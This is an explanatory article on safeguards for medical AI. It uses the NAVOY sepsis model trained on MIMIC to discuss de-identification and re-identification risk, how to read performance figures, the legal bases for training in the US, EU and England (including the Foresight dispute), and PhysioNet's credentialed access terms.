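# Safeguards for medical AI: data licences, credentialed access and audit before clinical use

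## How patient records become a clinical AI system, and who can be harmed

A clinical AI system is a computer program that uses patterns from earlier patients' records to estimate something about a current patient, such as the chance that an infection is turning dangerous. Developers extract these patterns, in a process called training, from thousands of hospital records that doctors and nurses wrote while treating people. Every such system therefore involves both the people whose records trained it and the patients whose doctors later consult it.

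Either group can be harmed. Lawmakers, hospitals and researchers have developed many safeguards, including contracts, locked-down computers, hospital trials and government review, but a safeguard that helps one group may do nothing for the other. It is therefore useful to ask which harm each one addresses, which is easier with a real system as an example.

### From an intensive care unit in Boston to one in Malmö

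NAVOY Sepsis, a program from the Swedish company AlgoDx, warns intensive-care staff when a patient is likely to develop sepsis within the next three hours. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that can shut down organs, and each hour without antibiotics raises the risk of death. The program was trained on the records of patients in Boston and now has approval for sale in Europe and the United States.

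Their hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, recorded their heart rates, blood tests and drugs during routine care. Together with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it turns such records into a research database called MIMIC. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works for a later version of the database than the one AlgoDx used. The hospital's institutional review board, a committee that vets research on human subjects, approved the sharing without requiring patients' informed consent. The database team left out children and anyone on a list of people who needed extra protection. They gave each patient a random number and shifted all of that patient's dates by the same random amount. Two programs searched the free text for identifiers, and the team replaced every identifier that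 either program flagged with three underscores. Outside researchers get access after they train in research ethics and sign a data use agreement, in which they promise to use the data only for scientific research, to keep it secure and not to try to identify anyone.

AlgoDx made the next decisions. It used MIMIC-III, which covers 61,532 intensive-care stays by 38,597 adults between 2001 and 2012. *A Machine Learning Sepsis Prediction Algorithm for Intended Intensive Care Unit Use* (Persson, Östling and colleagues, 2021) explains that the developers first had to define sepsis using data recorded in the database. Their definition required antibiotics and a laboratory culture ordered close together, plus a rise of at least two points on a standard organ-failure score. They dropped every stay logged in one of the unit's two record systems, because that system under-reported negative blood cultures.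 They also dropped patients who had received antibiotics before reaching intensive care, and anyone with no measurements for one or more of the 20 variables they wanted. Fewer than 2,900 stays remained. The developers used these to train a neural network, a program whose many internal numbers a computer adjusts until its outputs fit the examples. It takes four hours of routine measurements and makes a new prediction every hour.

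The program then received its CE mark, which permits sale in Europe, in May 2021 (Medical Device Developments, *AlgoDx gets FDA clearance for NAVOY CDS sepsis detection software*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in August 2024 (Rani, 2024, *AlgoDx's software receives FDA 510(k) clearance for sepsis prediction*). When the CE mark was granted, the intensive care unit of Skåne University Hospital in Malmö was already testing the program in a trial of 304 patients that ran from December 2020 to September 2021. *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (2024) reports that patients were randomly assigned either to a group for which staff received alerts or to a group for which the program made predictions without alerting staff. The doctor at the bedside made the final decision and could act on an alert or ignore it.

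### What de-identification takes out

De-identified data are records stripped of names and other direct identifiers, though a person may still be recognisable from what remains. Pseudonymised data are de-identified records that keep a code, which someone with the key can use to link them back to a person. MIMIC's random patient numbers are such a code for as long as anybody keeps the table that matches numbers to patients. Random numbers are a good choice because some codes computed from patients' details can help an attacker re-identify them. *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* compared six kinds of computed code, each shared alongside sex, year of birth and a three-digit postcode. An attacker could re-identify between 0% and 45% of 25 million people, depending on how the code was computed.

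The legal consequences of these terms vary from place to place. In Britain and the European Union, de-identified data count as pseudonymised and remain personal data under the law (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*). Only anonymised data are exempt, meaning data from which nobody is likely to identify a person by any means they could reasonably be expected to use.

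American law is more permissive for the holder of the data. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets out two ways a hospital can de-identify records under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The first, known as Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, email addresses, record numbers and full-face photographs. It must also remove every part of a date except the year, and most geography smaller than a state, though it may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Ages over 89 go into a single group, "90 or older". The last item on the list covers any other unique number, characteristic or code, except a linking code that is not derived from information about the patient and whose key the hospital keeps to itself. The hospital must also have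 no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

The second route is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical training judges that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small", and documents how they reached that view. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small", and no specific degree or certificate qualifies someone as an expert. Some experts put an end date on their judgement because computers improve and more data about people becomes available.

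Either route takes the data outside HIPAA's privacy rule, but HHS concedes that the remaining risk "is not zero". A small invented table with no names shows why.

| Record | Age | Sex | Admitted | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | F | 3 March 2019 | Pneumonia |
| B | 47 | F | 9 March 2019 | Botulism |
| C | 62 | M | 14 May 2019 | Heart failure |
| D | 62 | M | 2 October 2019 | Heart failure |
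| E | 101 | F | 11 June 2019 | Hip fracture |

Suppose a neighbour looks through this table. Records C and D match in age, sex and diagnosis, but if the neighbour remembers an ambulance outside the house next door in mid-May, the dates show which record belongs to the man who lives there. The neighbour doesn't need a date to identify record E, since few towns have more than one or two women aged 101. A local newspaper story about home-canned beans identifies the woman in record B.

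Applying the checklist reduces the dates to "2019", so C and D become indistinguishable. E's age becomes "90 or older", which other patients would share in a release of realistic size. B is still the only case of botulism. If the hospital knew about the newspaper story, it would fail the actual-knowledge test; HHS gives a similar example of a much-publicised multiple birth. If it did not know, it could release the record. Patients can also be identified without a newspaper story. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) points out that in children's cancer care, a named facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can together identify a child after every listed identifier has been removed.

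### How much risk is left

The neighbour's method also works on a large scale if the attacker knows enough about each patient. Cohen, Jacob and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability*, using the records of 1.9 million patients of the Paris public hospitals. The simulated attacker knew each patient's sex, date of birth, dates of admission and discharge, hospitals visited and, if the patient had died, date of death. When the dates in the records were left unaltered, these details were enough to pick out 94% of patients.

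Shifting all of one patient's dates by the same amount, as MIMIC does, helped only a little, because the gaps between events stay the same and a person's series of gaps is often unique. Shifting the date of birth separately cut the number of unique records to between a half and a quarter, but made ages wrong. The 94% figure does not carry over to MIMIC, because its data come from one hospital and so give an attacker no list of hospitals to work with. Few attackers also know the exact dates of anyone's admissions, though a spouse might. But developers need the gaps too, because nobody can train a program to predict sepsis three hours ahead on records that don't show how many hours passed between events.

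Doctors' notes are harder to de-identify because someone has to find the identifiers in the text before removing them. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a program that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while simple dictionary tools found 97%. Even finding every identifier may not be enough to protect patients' identities. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 222,949 notes from a New York hospital, removed the identifiers with a standard tool, and trained a language model to guess six facts about each patient, such as sex, borough and type of insurance, from the remaining text. They then searched a full list of the hospital's patients for those who matched the guesses and picked one match at random. At best this found the right person 0.34% of the time, about one patient in 300, compared with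 0.0091% for an attacker who always guessed the most common answer.

One in 300 is low, and the attack assumed access to the complete patient list and to training notes with known answers. Morris (2024), in *DIRI*, reports a much higher rate, with 9% of notes matched to their patients after the best of three tools had removed identifiers. The attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but both show that the clinical content itself can identify patients, which removing a checklist of identifiers won't prevent. Results like these do not oblige an American hospital to change anything. HHS says that knowing about such studies is not "actual knowledge" that a recipient will use the methods.

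However, nobody has reported a real victim. Ford and colleagues found no report of re-identification or harm from MIMIC-III in all the years researchers have had it. This is weak evidence that no one has been harmed, because a person recognised in a research file would have no obvious way of finding out.

### What the performance figures mean

For the other group, the patients treated with the program's help, the risk depends on how often it misses a condition or flags one that isn't there. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the program does not flag. Most programs produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, called the operating point, at which the score triggers an alert. Lowering it catches more sepsis but also raises more false alarms. AlgoDx set its threshold to catch about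 80% of cases. Another hospital warning score, eCART, has default thresholds of 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk, according to a summary of its FDA filing by Innolitics, a company that republishes such records.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises how well the score ranks patients across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the stated risks match the actual rates. If a program is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% risk develop the condition. A program can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it doubles every patient's stated risk.

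A nurse can't tell from these figures alone how often an alert is right, because that also depends on how common the condition is. In Malmö the program had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.78. Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 will develop sepsis, it would correctly flag 160 and wrongly flag 176 of the other 800, so a little under half of its alerts would be right. On a ward where only 50 in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same program would give 40 correct alerts and 209 false ones, so 84% of its alerts would be wrong. Innolitics' *CLEWICU System* summarises a test of another intensive-care program on MIMIC-III, in which sensitivity was 69% and specificity 87%, but only 10% of the alerts were correct.

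It also matters whose records the figures come from. Persson and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 on their development data and 0.84 on records they had held back. They call the second test external validation, but the held-back records came from the same Boston database and covered only 95 stays. Sepsis was set at 20% of the sample, so there were roughly 19 septic patients, and the program missed about five of them. The Malmö result is much better evidence, since it comes from another continent and from patients whom the developers had not selected from an archive. Sjövall and Persson (2022) state in *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* that the trial's primary objective was to check the accuracy of the predictions. Accuracy alone does not show whether patients do better when their doctors receive the alerts.

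### Two groups, two kinds of harm

People whose records are in the data face three risks. Their records may be exposed through a leak or by a researcher who passes them on, someone may re-identify them, and their data may be used in ways they never agreed to. Ford and colleagues report that members of the public fear the first two could lead to identity theft, trouble with employers or insurers, or a spouse learning about their sexual or reproductive history. These harms probably fall hardest on minorities, who are easier to identify and often have more to lose.

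The third harm is that patients' records may be used in ways they object to, even without a leak or an attack. The Boston patients came in for treatment, a committee waived the requirement for their consent, and a company in Stockholm now sells a product trained on their records. Some of them might welcome this, but others might object to the commercial use, as do some people whom researchers have consulted on such uses. Patients who distrust what happens to their records may also tell their doctors less. A trained model can also retain details of individual records, which could then be exposed through the model as well as the database.

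Patients treated with the program's help face missed diagnoses and false alarms. A missed case may delay antibiotics if staff have come to rely on the alert. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary drugs, and repeated false alarms can lead staff to ignore alerts. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a widely used commercial sepsis model that caught 33% of cases when outsiders tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, and 12% of its alerts were correct. The same review reports a study of a different system in five hospitals, where the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment, among patients whose clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. Clinicians' response times were not randomised, so part of that difference may have other causes. But if even half of it is real, withholding such tools would also lead to deaths.

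The system may also work less well for some groups of these patients, and an average can hide this. Of the 405 septic stays in the data behind NAVOY, 18 were of people under 30. At that rate, a test with about 19 septic patients would include about one person under 30. The program could fail badly in young adults with little effect on the overall figures.

Protecting the first group can harm the second. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* explains that, to comply with the rule on ages over 89, its makers shifted the birth dates of the oldest patients, who now appear to be more than 300 years old. Age is one of NAVOY's 20 inputs. Anyone who trains a program of this kind on MIMIC-III has to notice the false ages and then either drop those patients or guess how old they were, and very old patients are common enough in intensive care for the choice to matter. When Cohen and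 colleagues applied a stronger protection, requiring every Paris patient to share their details with at least four others, they had to delete more than 99% of the records. Any such exercise removes people with unusual histories first, so a program trained on the remaining records will have had little chance to learn to assess patients like them correctly.

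## Legal permission to train on patient records

To train a model on hospital records lawfully, a hospital needs either the patients' consent or a legal rule that permits training without it. Developers mostly look for a rule, because training takes thousands of old records and many of the patients have moved or died. American, EU and English law all provide such rules, but they differ in who decides and whether a patient can refuse.

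### The United States

HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and the vendors that handle records for them. They may use identifiable records to treat patients, send bills and run their own organisations. For research they normally need each patient's written permission, but there are several ways a developer can obtain records without that permission.

| Route | What the developer can receive | What it takes |
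|---|---|---|
| De-identified data | Records without the listed identifiers, or records that an expert judges to carry very little risk | Nothing further under HIPAA |
| Limited data set | Exact dates, ages, towns and postcodes, but no names or record numbers | A data use agreement |
| Waiver | The identifiable records that the research needs | Approval from an ethics or privacy board |
| Vendor contract | The records a vendor needs to do its job for the hospital | A contract with the hospital |

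The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, exempts de-identified records much as HIPAA does, because a study of records does not count as research on people if the researchers cannot readily identify the subjects. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (2026) relied on this for an AI system that writes exercise plans. It used data from All of Us, a federal programme whose volunteers agree to broad research use when they enrol, and needed no further ethics review. The Boston patients in MIMIC gave no such agreement, but their de-identified records have the same status under both rules as the volunteers'.

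Developers who need real dates can ask for a limited data set. HIPAA still covers it, and the hospital may release it only for research, public health or running health services. The recipient must promise not to identify or contact anyone. That promise matters a good deal because exact admission and discharge dates made patients easy to single out in the Paris simulation.

An institutional review board can waive the need for patients' permission if it finds that the risk to privacy is minimal, that the researchers have a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as they can, and that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without identifiable records. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, obtained a waiver for a model that forecasts what will happen to intensive-care patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The team cannot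 share those records because they contain protected information, but anyone who qualifies can get the MIMIC-IV records that the team also used. Large projects can meet the practicability test more easily, because a researcher can telephone 50 patients for permission but no board expects anyone to telephone 50,000.

A hospital can also give identifiable records to a vendor working for it, under a contract that limits the vendor to using them for that work and for its own administration. Improving a product for other customers does not fit easily into either category. However, the contract, which patients rarely see, can allow the vendor to de-identify the records, and the vendor may then train on the de-identified data.

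### Two American disputes from late 2026

On 5 November 2026 Weill Cornell Medicine, a New York medical school and clinic network, announced that unnamed people had put patients' radiology information into AI tools for a research project. The institution discovered this on 6 September (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*). The patients had not given permission, and the work broke the institution's privacy policies. The information included medical record numbers, scan identification numbers, dates and times, doctors' names, diagnoses and treatment plans. It did not include patients' names, addresses, telephone numbers, social security numbers or financial details.

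Leaving out the names did not de-identify these records, because record numbers and exact dates are both on HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers. The record numbers would also disqualify the files as a limited data set. Weill Cornell says it has found no sign that unauthorised people saw the information or that anyone misused it. It has suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and given staff more training. Other researchers have used such tools without this problem. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of intensive-care records in the German city of Mannheim, used several commercial AI models for comments on its manuscript but gave them no patient-level data.

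The other dispute involves the vendor Abridge, which sells a program that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. In late November a mother using the name Jane Doe sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio over the tool in federal court. According to WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026), her complaint alleges that the hospital recorded her children's appointments without meaningful consent, and that nobody told families the tool was "listening, capturing, and preserving every word spoken in the room". *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes a further allegation that the recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products. The appointments included mental health care. The mother is seeking damages and a court order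 to stop the hospital using the tool.

The hospital told Van Alstin that it strongly disputes the allegations and that what it uses is secure and HIPAA-compliant. It declined to discuss details of the pending case. No court has ruled on any of the claims. Van Alstin writes that the case already has class-action status, but WHIO reports only that the mother has filed a class action. Judges usually decide whether to certify a class long after one is filed.

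Even if the hospital is right about HIPAA, the mother could still have a case. HIPAA lets a hospital send recordings to a vendor that writes its notes. Whether Abridge may train on them depends on the contract and on what it did to the recordings first, since a voiceprint is one of HIPAA's 18 identifiers. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so those who object tend to sue under other laws. O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reports a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, which generally requires everyone in a conversation to agree to a recording. Ohio's law generally requires only one person's agreement, which could be the doctor's.

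### The European Union

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that collects personal data must specify its purpose and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. Scientific research counts as compatible with any original purpose, as long as the researchers take precautions such as pseudonymisation and use no more data than they need. The regulation's preamble defines research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development, so a company that trains a sepsis program can qualify.

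The developer also needs an exception to the GDPR's general ban on processing health data, such as explicit consent or research under an EU or national law. National laws vary, so a project that can go ahead without consent in one country may need it in another. In Mannheim, a medical ethics commission approved the intensive-care study with a waiver of consent. Many hospitals don't share their records even with developers who meet all these conditions, and the GDPR doesn't oblige them to.

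The European Health Data Space, a regulation the EU adopted in 2025, creates a permit for reusing health data. Hospitals will have to supply the records that a permit covers. For example, if AlgoDx wants to retrain NAVOY, its sepsis program, on intensive-care records from across Sweden in 2030, it could apply for a permit.

1. AlgoDx applies to Sweden's health data access body, a public authority that each member state must set up. It states its purpose, the records it needs, for how long, and how it will protect them. Anonymised data are the default, so AlgoDx must explain why it needs pseudonymised records. It would presumably argue that it has to follow each patient hour by hour.

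2. The access body checks the purpose. The regulation expressly allows training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in medical devices, as part of research meant to benefit patients, professionals or health services. It forbids using the data to make decisions that harm the people concerned, to set terms for their jobs, insurance or credit, to advertise, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco.

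3. The body has three months from a complete application to decide, and can give itself three more. A permit can last up to ten years, with one extension of up to ten.

4. The body asks the hospitals for the records, which they normally have three months to supply. It then makes them available in a secure research environment. AlgoDx may take out only data that are not personal, which raises the question of whether the trained model itself is personal data.

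5. AlgoDx must publish its results within 18 months of finishing. If it tries to re-identify patients or uses the records for a forbidden purpose, the body can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse that choice later. An opt-out affects only permits that the body grants afterwards. If a Malmö patient opts out the day after AlgoDx gets its permit, AlgoDx can keep using that patient's records while the permit lasts. Member states may let public bodies override opt-outs for certain important public purposes, but a company could not use that power for its own product.

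The regulation came into force on 26 March 2025, but as adopted, its rules on permits and opt-outs apply only from 26 March 2029, and those on some kinds of data, including genetic and clinical trial data, from 26 March 2031. Finland already has a national permit authority, Findata, which works in a similar way. Developers elsewhere will depend on the GDPR and national law for at least two more years.

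### England

England kept the GDPR's rules after Britain left the EU, but its doctors also have an older duty of confidence, which judges developed. A doctor may disclose confidential patient information for purposes other than that patient's care only if the patient agrees, a statute allows or requires it, or an overriding public interest justifies it. Researchers who want identifiable records without consent can apply for permission to the Health Research Authority, which takes advice from an independent group.

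Under data protection law, a data controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and is answerable for that use. A GP practice is the controller of its own patients' records, but ministers can order NHS England, the body that runs the health service, to collect copies. NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Data Provision Notice* states that practices are then legally required to supply the data. In such a case, a patient's confidence depends more on the terms of the minister's order, known as a direction, than on the GP's decisions. OpenSAFELY, a research platform that began during the pandemic, leaves doctors more control. The records stay on the computers of the companies that run GPs' record systems, and Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reports that nobody can use them for the platform's new non-Covid research until practices signal their approval.

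Patients can use the national data opt-out to refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning. The opt-out has large exceptions. For example, it does not stop uses that NHS England regards as involving only anonymised data, and the health service set it aside for pandemic work. Patients can also hand in a separate form at their GP surgery to stop their GP record from leaving the practice for purposes other than care.

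### Foresight

All these rules applied when researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model called Foresight on the records of almost everyone in England. Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history from the events before it, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The researchers had trained an earlier version on the records of 1.5 million patients at one London hospital, according to their slides in *UK AI 2025* (2025). For the national version, NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes de-identified records of about 57 million people between November 2018 and December 2023, with more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types. The records and the model were to stay in NHS England's secure research environment.

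Some of those records came from GPs. In 2020 the government ordered the collection of coded GP records from across England, for Covid-19 purposes only, as NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research Service* confirms. NHS England then signed a data sharing agreement with a consortium of researchers brought together by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. The centre belongs to the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), and its own board approved individual projects under the agreement, including Foresight, which began in 2023.

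After the researchers announced the model in May 2025, doctors' representatives learned that GP data had gone into it. The joint GP IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England that month to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The RCGP (2025) said that GPs, as data controllers, wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

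NHS England paused the project at the start of June while its data protection officer reviewed it. NHS England defended the arrangements in Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), saying that only approved researchers could access the records, that staff would check any results before they left the environment, and that the GPs' advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement.

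That last point seems harder to reconcile with the doctors' surprise. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of health records, offered an explanation in a complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). It cites official minutes in which the GPs' group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, and says they never mention Foresight. If so, both sides are right, because the doctors reviewed an agreement about Covid research, but nobody consulted them again when one of the projects under it turned out to be a general model of human illness.

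It is less clear whether Foresight was Covid research at all. medConfidential has accused the researchers of stressing the Covid limit only after the outcry. This is at least partly unfair, because Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported the limit on 8 May, a month before the pause. But the researchers' ambitions were much wider than Covid. HDR UK's register entry for the project includes simulating clinical trials and developing "UK Sovereign foundation models", which are large general models that others can adapt to many tasks. The announcement promised predictions of heart attacks and hospital admissions. Almost any illness can be connected to the pandemic, if only because so many people waited longer for treatment, so the Covid limit does not exclude much.

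medConfidential also argued that the records remained personal data, as all pseudonymised records do under British law. The dates on which a woman gave birth stay in the file, and three such dates are almost certainly unique to her. Anyone who knows them could find the rest of her history. A minister had nonetheless called the data "anonymised" when the project was announced.

The pause had effects beyond Foresight. According to medConfidential's reading of the minutes, NHS England stopped relying on the centre's board in June 2025 and sent the board's pending projects to the independent Advisory Group for Data, which did not support most of them. This is better evidence of a weak approval process than anything about Foresight itself, because the board had already approved these projects.

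The ICO's conclusions are known mainly through its critics. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO accepted that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, and that this was a Covid project. The ICO's disclosure log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that in September 2025 it released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model. medConfidential thinks that a preprint the researchers posted in August 2026 undermines the finding about HDR UK, because it credits one of the charity's former leaders with coordinating approvals and tells people who want access to contact the centre. This is weak evidence, since someone can coordinate approvals without deciding them, and a contact address proves little. The centre's own rules, which medConfidential quoted in its complaint, are stronger evidence because they state that its board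 "decides whether each project is approved".

According to the preprint, the researchers had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training set, and had begun to measure how well it predicted outcomes directly or indirectly linked to Covid. They had not yet asked to take those results out of the secure environment when NHS England stopped their access. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential asks what the claims of success in 2025 could have been based on. The earlier hospital model gave some reason for optimism, but nobody outside the environment has seen checked results for the national model, so its benefits are still unproven.

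The project is still on hold, and medConfidential says that nobody has submitted it to the Advisory Group for Data. A legal order made in February 2026, NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026), does not allow it to resume. The order lets approved studies outside Covid research use the pandemic GP records, but only for participants who have given explicit consent or had someone else agree on their behalf. medConfidential calls this the formal tearing up of the Covid promise, but the promise still applies to people who never joined a study. The RCGP, which had objected to Foresight, told Pulse that it had long favoured sharing GP records where patients had specifically agreed.

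### Broad use against promises

The case for using everyone's records without asking is strongest for rare diseases. A condition that affects one person in 100,000 would appear about 570 times in the records of 57 million people, but only about 15 times among the 1.5 million behind the earlier Foresight model. A model can't learn much about a disease from 15 people, especially how it differs between children and adults. In NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the lead researcher, Chris Tomlinson, makes the same argument for minority groups, whom research often leaves out. Asking for consent can make such gaps worse, because people who agree often differ from those who refuse or never reply. This most harms the patients whom future models will be used to treat, and they have no say in whether earlier patients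 consent.

Cathie Sudlow, a former chief scientist of HDR UK and a co-author of the preprint, argued in evidence to a parliamentary committee, quoted by medConfidential, that the emergency access granted for Covid could bring equal or greater benefits against heart disease, cancer and dementia. These diseases kill more people in an ordinary year than most emergencies do.

The opposing argument is that the public accepted an unusually wide collection of GP records in 2020 because there was an emergency and the government said it would use them only for that. If the government treats such a limit as temporary, people will reasonably doubt the next one, and some will tell their doctors less or opt out of all data sharing. Research would then lose data too, and from the people with most to hide, such as those with addictions or sexually transmitted infections. Nobody has measured how large this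 effect would be after Foresight, so it is only a plausible risk.

General-purpose models make promises of this kind harder to keep. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers are reusing brain recordings, some collected decades ago under tight rules, for open-ended applications. A committee can compare a conventional study's question with what patients agreed to, but Foresight can estimate the likelihood of any event in its vocabulary. Restricting it to Covid limits what researchers may ask it, but it has already learned from everything else in the records. NHS England's case study lists expanding beyond Covid among the team's next steps.

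The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. If one patient in 20 opted out, a national dataset would still hold about 540 of those 570 people with the rare disease, assuming they were no more likely than others to refuse. Respecting refusals would therefore lose far fewer records than requiring everyone to opt in. Submitting a project to an independent group before training starts is also a small burden. The rare-disease argument supports building a very large dataset, but it doesn't justify collecting that dataset under one promise and using it under another. A government that wants general models trained on GP records could say so and let people object.

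### Permission is not a safety test

All the bodies in this section look at the training records and the people in them. A review board that waives consent for a sepsis study has to judge the risk to the people whose records researchers will read. Under the Common Rule, it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the findings, which include any harm to later patients. A European access body will ask whether a project aims to benefit patients, but it will not measure whether the finished model does. A developer with a valid permit could still train a model as poor as the commercial sepsis model that caught a third of cases.

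## Data licences and credentialed access

Even when a hospital can lawfully share its records, someone must decide who gets a copy and what they may do with it. PhysioNet makes those decisions for MIMIC, the Boston intensive-care database. MIT's Laboratory for Computational Physiology runs this data-sharing website, which dates from 1999 and hosts more than 400 datasets, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25*. Merchant reports in *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard* that more than 15,000 scientific publications cited PhysioNet in 2025, and that researchers in machine learning and AI for health now dominate its user base.

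PhysioNet offers its data at four levels of access.

| Level | Who can download | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | Software, and data with little privacy risk |
| Restricted | Registered users who sign a data use agreement | More sensitive data, with no check on the individual user |
| Credentialed | Users who have passed a check by PhysioNet's staff and signed the agreement | Sensitive de-identified clinical records |
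| Contributor review | Credentialed users who sign the agreement and whose project plan the data's contributor approves | Data available only for particular kinds of research |

MIMIC-IV is at the credentialed level. HiRID, another intensive-care dataset, requires contributor review. Contributors choose an access level when they submit their data, but PhysioNet's editors can insist on a stricter one. They also require anything made from an existing dataset to carry terms at least as strict as the original's. A researcher who writes test questions about MIMIC's discharge notes can therefore share them through PhysioNet only with other credentialed users. The PhysioNet licence for HiRID contains the same nine clauses as the one for MIMIC, so HiRID's only extra protection is that the contributor can read a project plan and refuse it.

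### What the checks establish

A doctoral student who wants to train a model on MIMIC-IV opens a PhysioNet account and applies for credentialing, giving details of herself and her research. According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, someone on its team then verifies that she has a legitimate interest in the data. Because she is a student, she must name her supervisor, and the team may email the supervisor and wait for a reply. MIMIC's instructions also call for a reference from anyone not listed in an easy-to-find staff directory.

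An institutional email address speeds up verification, and so does a profile with ORCID, an organisation that gives researchers permanent identity numbers. According to ORCID (2022), PhysioNet's staff look at who supplied each entry in a profile. An entry from a university or a publisher is quicker to verify and inspires more confidence than one the researcher typed in. These checks give good evidence that a real person works at a real institution, but they can't show whether that person will use the data for the stated purpose.

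The student must also pass "Data or Specimens Only Research", an online course in research ethics and privacy from the CITI Program. In its *CITI Course Instructions*, PhysioNet tells applicants everywhere to register as MIT affiliates, which spares them a fee and lets PhysioNet check their training records directly with CITI. PhysioNet should therefore be able to catch a forged report. The record does not prove that the student took the course herself or that she will remember it in a year.

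The last step is for the student to sign a data use agreement on the web page of each dataset she wants. The agreement is between her and the MIT laboratory, and nobody at her university countersigns it. Some contributors have stricter requirements, such as those for the raw recordings behind one of PhysioNet's voice datasets, where researchers need their institution to sign off and get the files from a different website. For MIMIC, the student's own signature is enough. She can then work with the data through a cloud service, which is the recommended option, or download the whole database to her laptop, which nobody inspects.

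### What the user promises

Two overlapping documents set the terms: the PhysioNet Credentialed Health Data License 1.5.0, which has nine clauses, and the PhysioNet Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0, which has ten. Neither assigns anyone to look for breaches, so detection depends on who happens to be in a position to notice them.

| What the user promises | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|
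| Not to try to identify any person or institution in the data | Almost nobody, unless the user tells someone |
| To take reasonable care not to disclose identities in publications or other communications | Readers, journal editors, or a patient who recognises the case |
| Not to share access with anyone else | Colleagues, or a stranger who finds the files online |
| To take reasonable care to keep the data physically and electronically secure | The user's employer, or whoever finds the lost laptop |
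| To report promptly any details that might identify someone | Another user who comes across the same details |
| To use the data only for lawful scientific research | Colleagues, competitors, or readers of a product's published studies |
| To complete the required training and keep the certificate up to date | PhysioNet, which can ask CITI |
| To share the code behind published results | Anyone who reads the paper and looks for the code |
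| To remain bound after the agreement ends | Nobody in particular |

The promises that matter most to patients are the hardest to check. If a user matches a MIMIC record to a neighbour, the match leaves no trace on PhysioNet's computers. The promise to share code is easier to check, because any reader of a paper can see when the code is missing, but breaking it does not harm patients' privacy.

PhysioNet interprets the ban on sharing strictly. A lecturer may not share MIMIC with a class, or a team leader with a team, because each person must get access individually. A paper may not print a patient's note or scan as an example without that patient's explicit consent. Users may not identify patients and so cannot ask for consent, which makes this effectively a ban. PhysioNet suggests inventing an example or reusing one from the original MIMIC papers.

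Requiring users to report identifiers can improve the data. Programs that strip names from free text miss some, and thousands of researchers reading the notes will find a few of them. A user who finds one must email its exact location to PhysioNet, which can then remove it. Reporting takes a few minutes and carries no penalty, so most people who notice a name probably have little reason not to report it.

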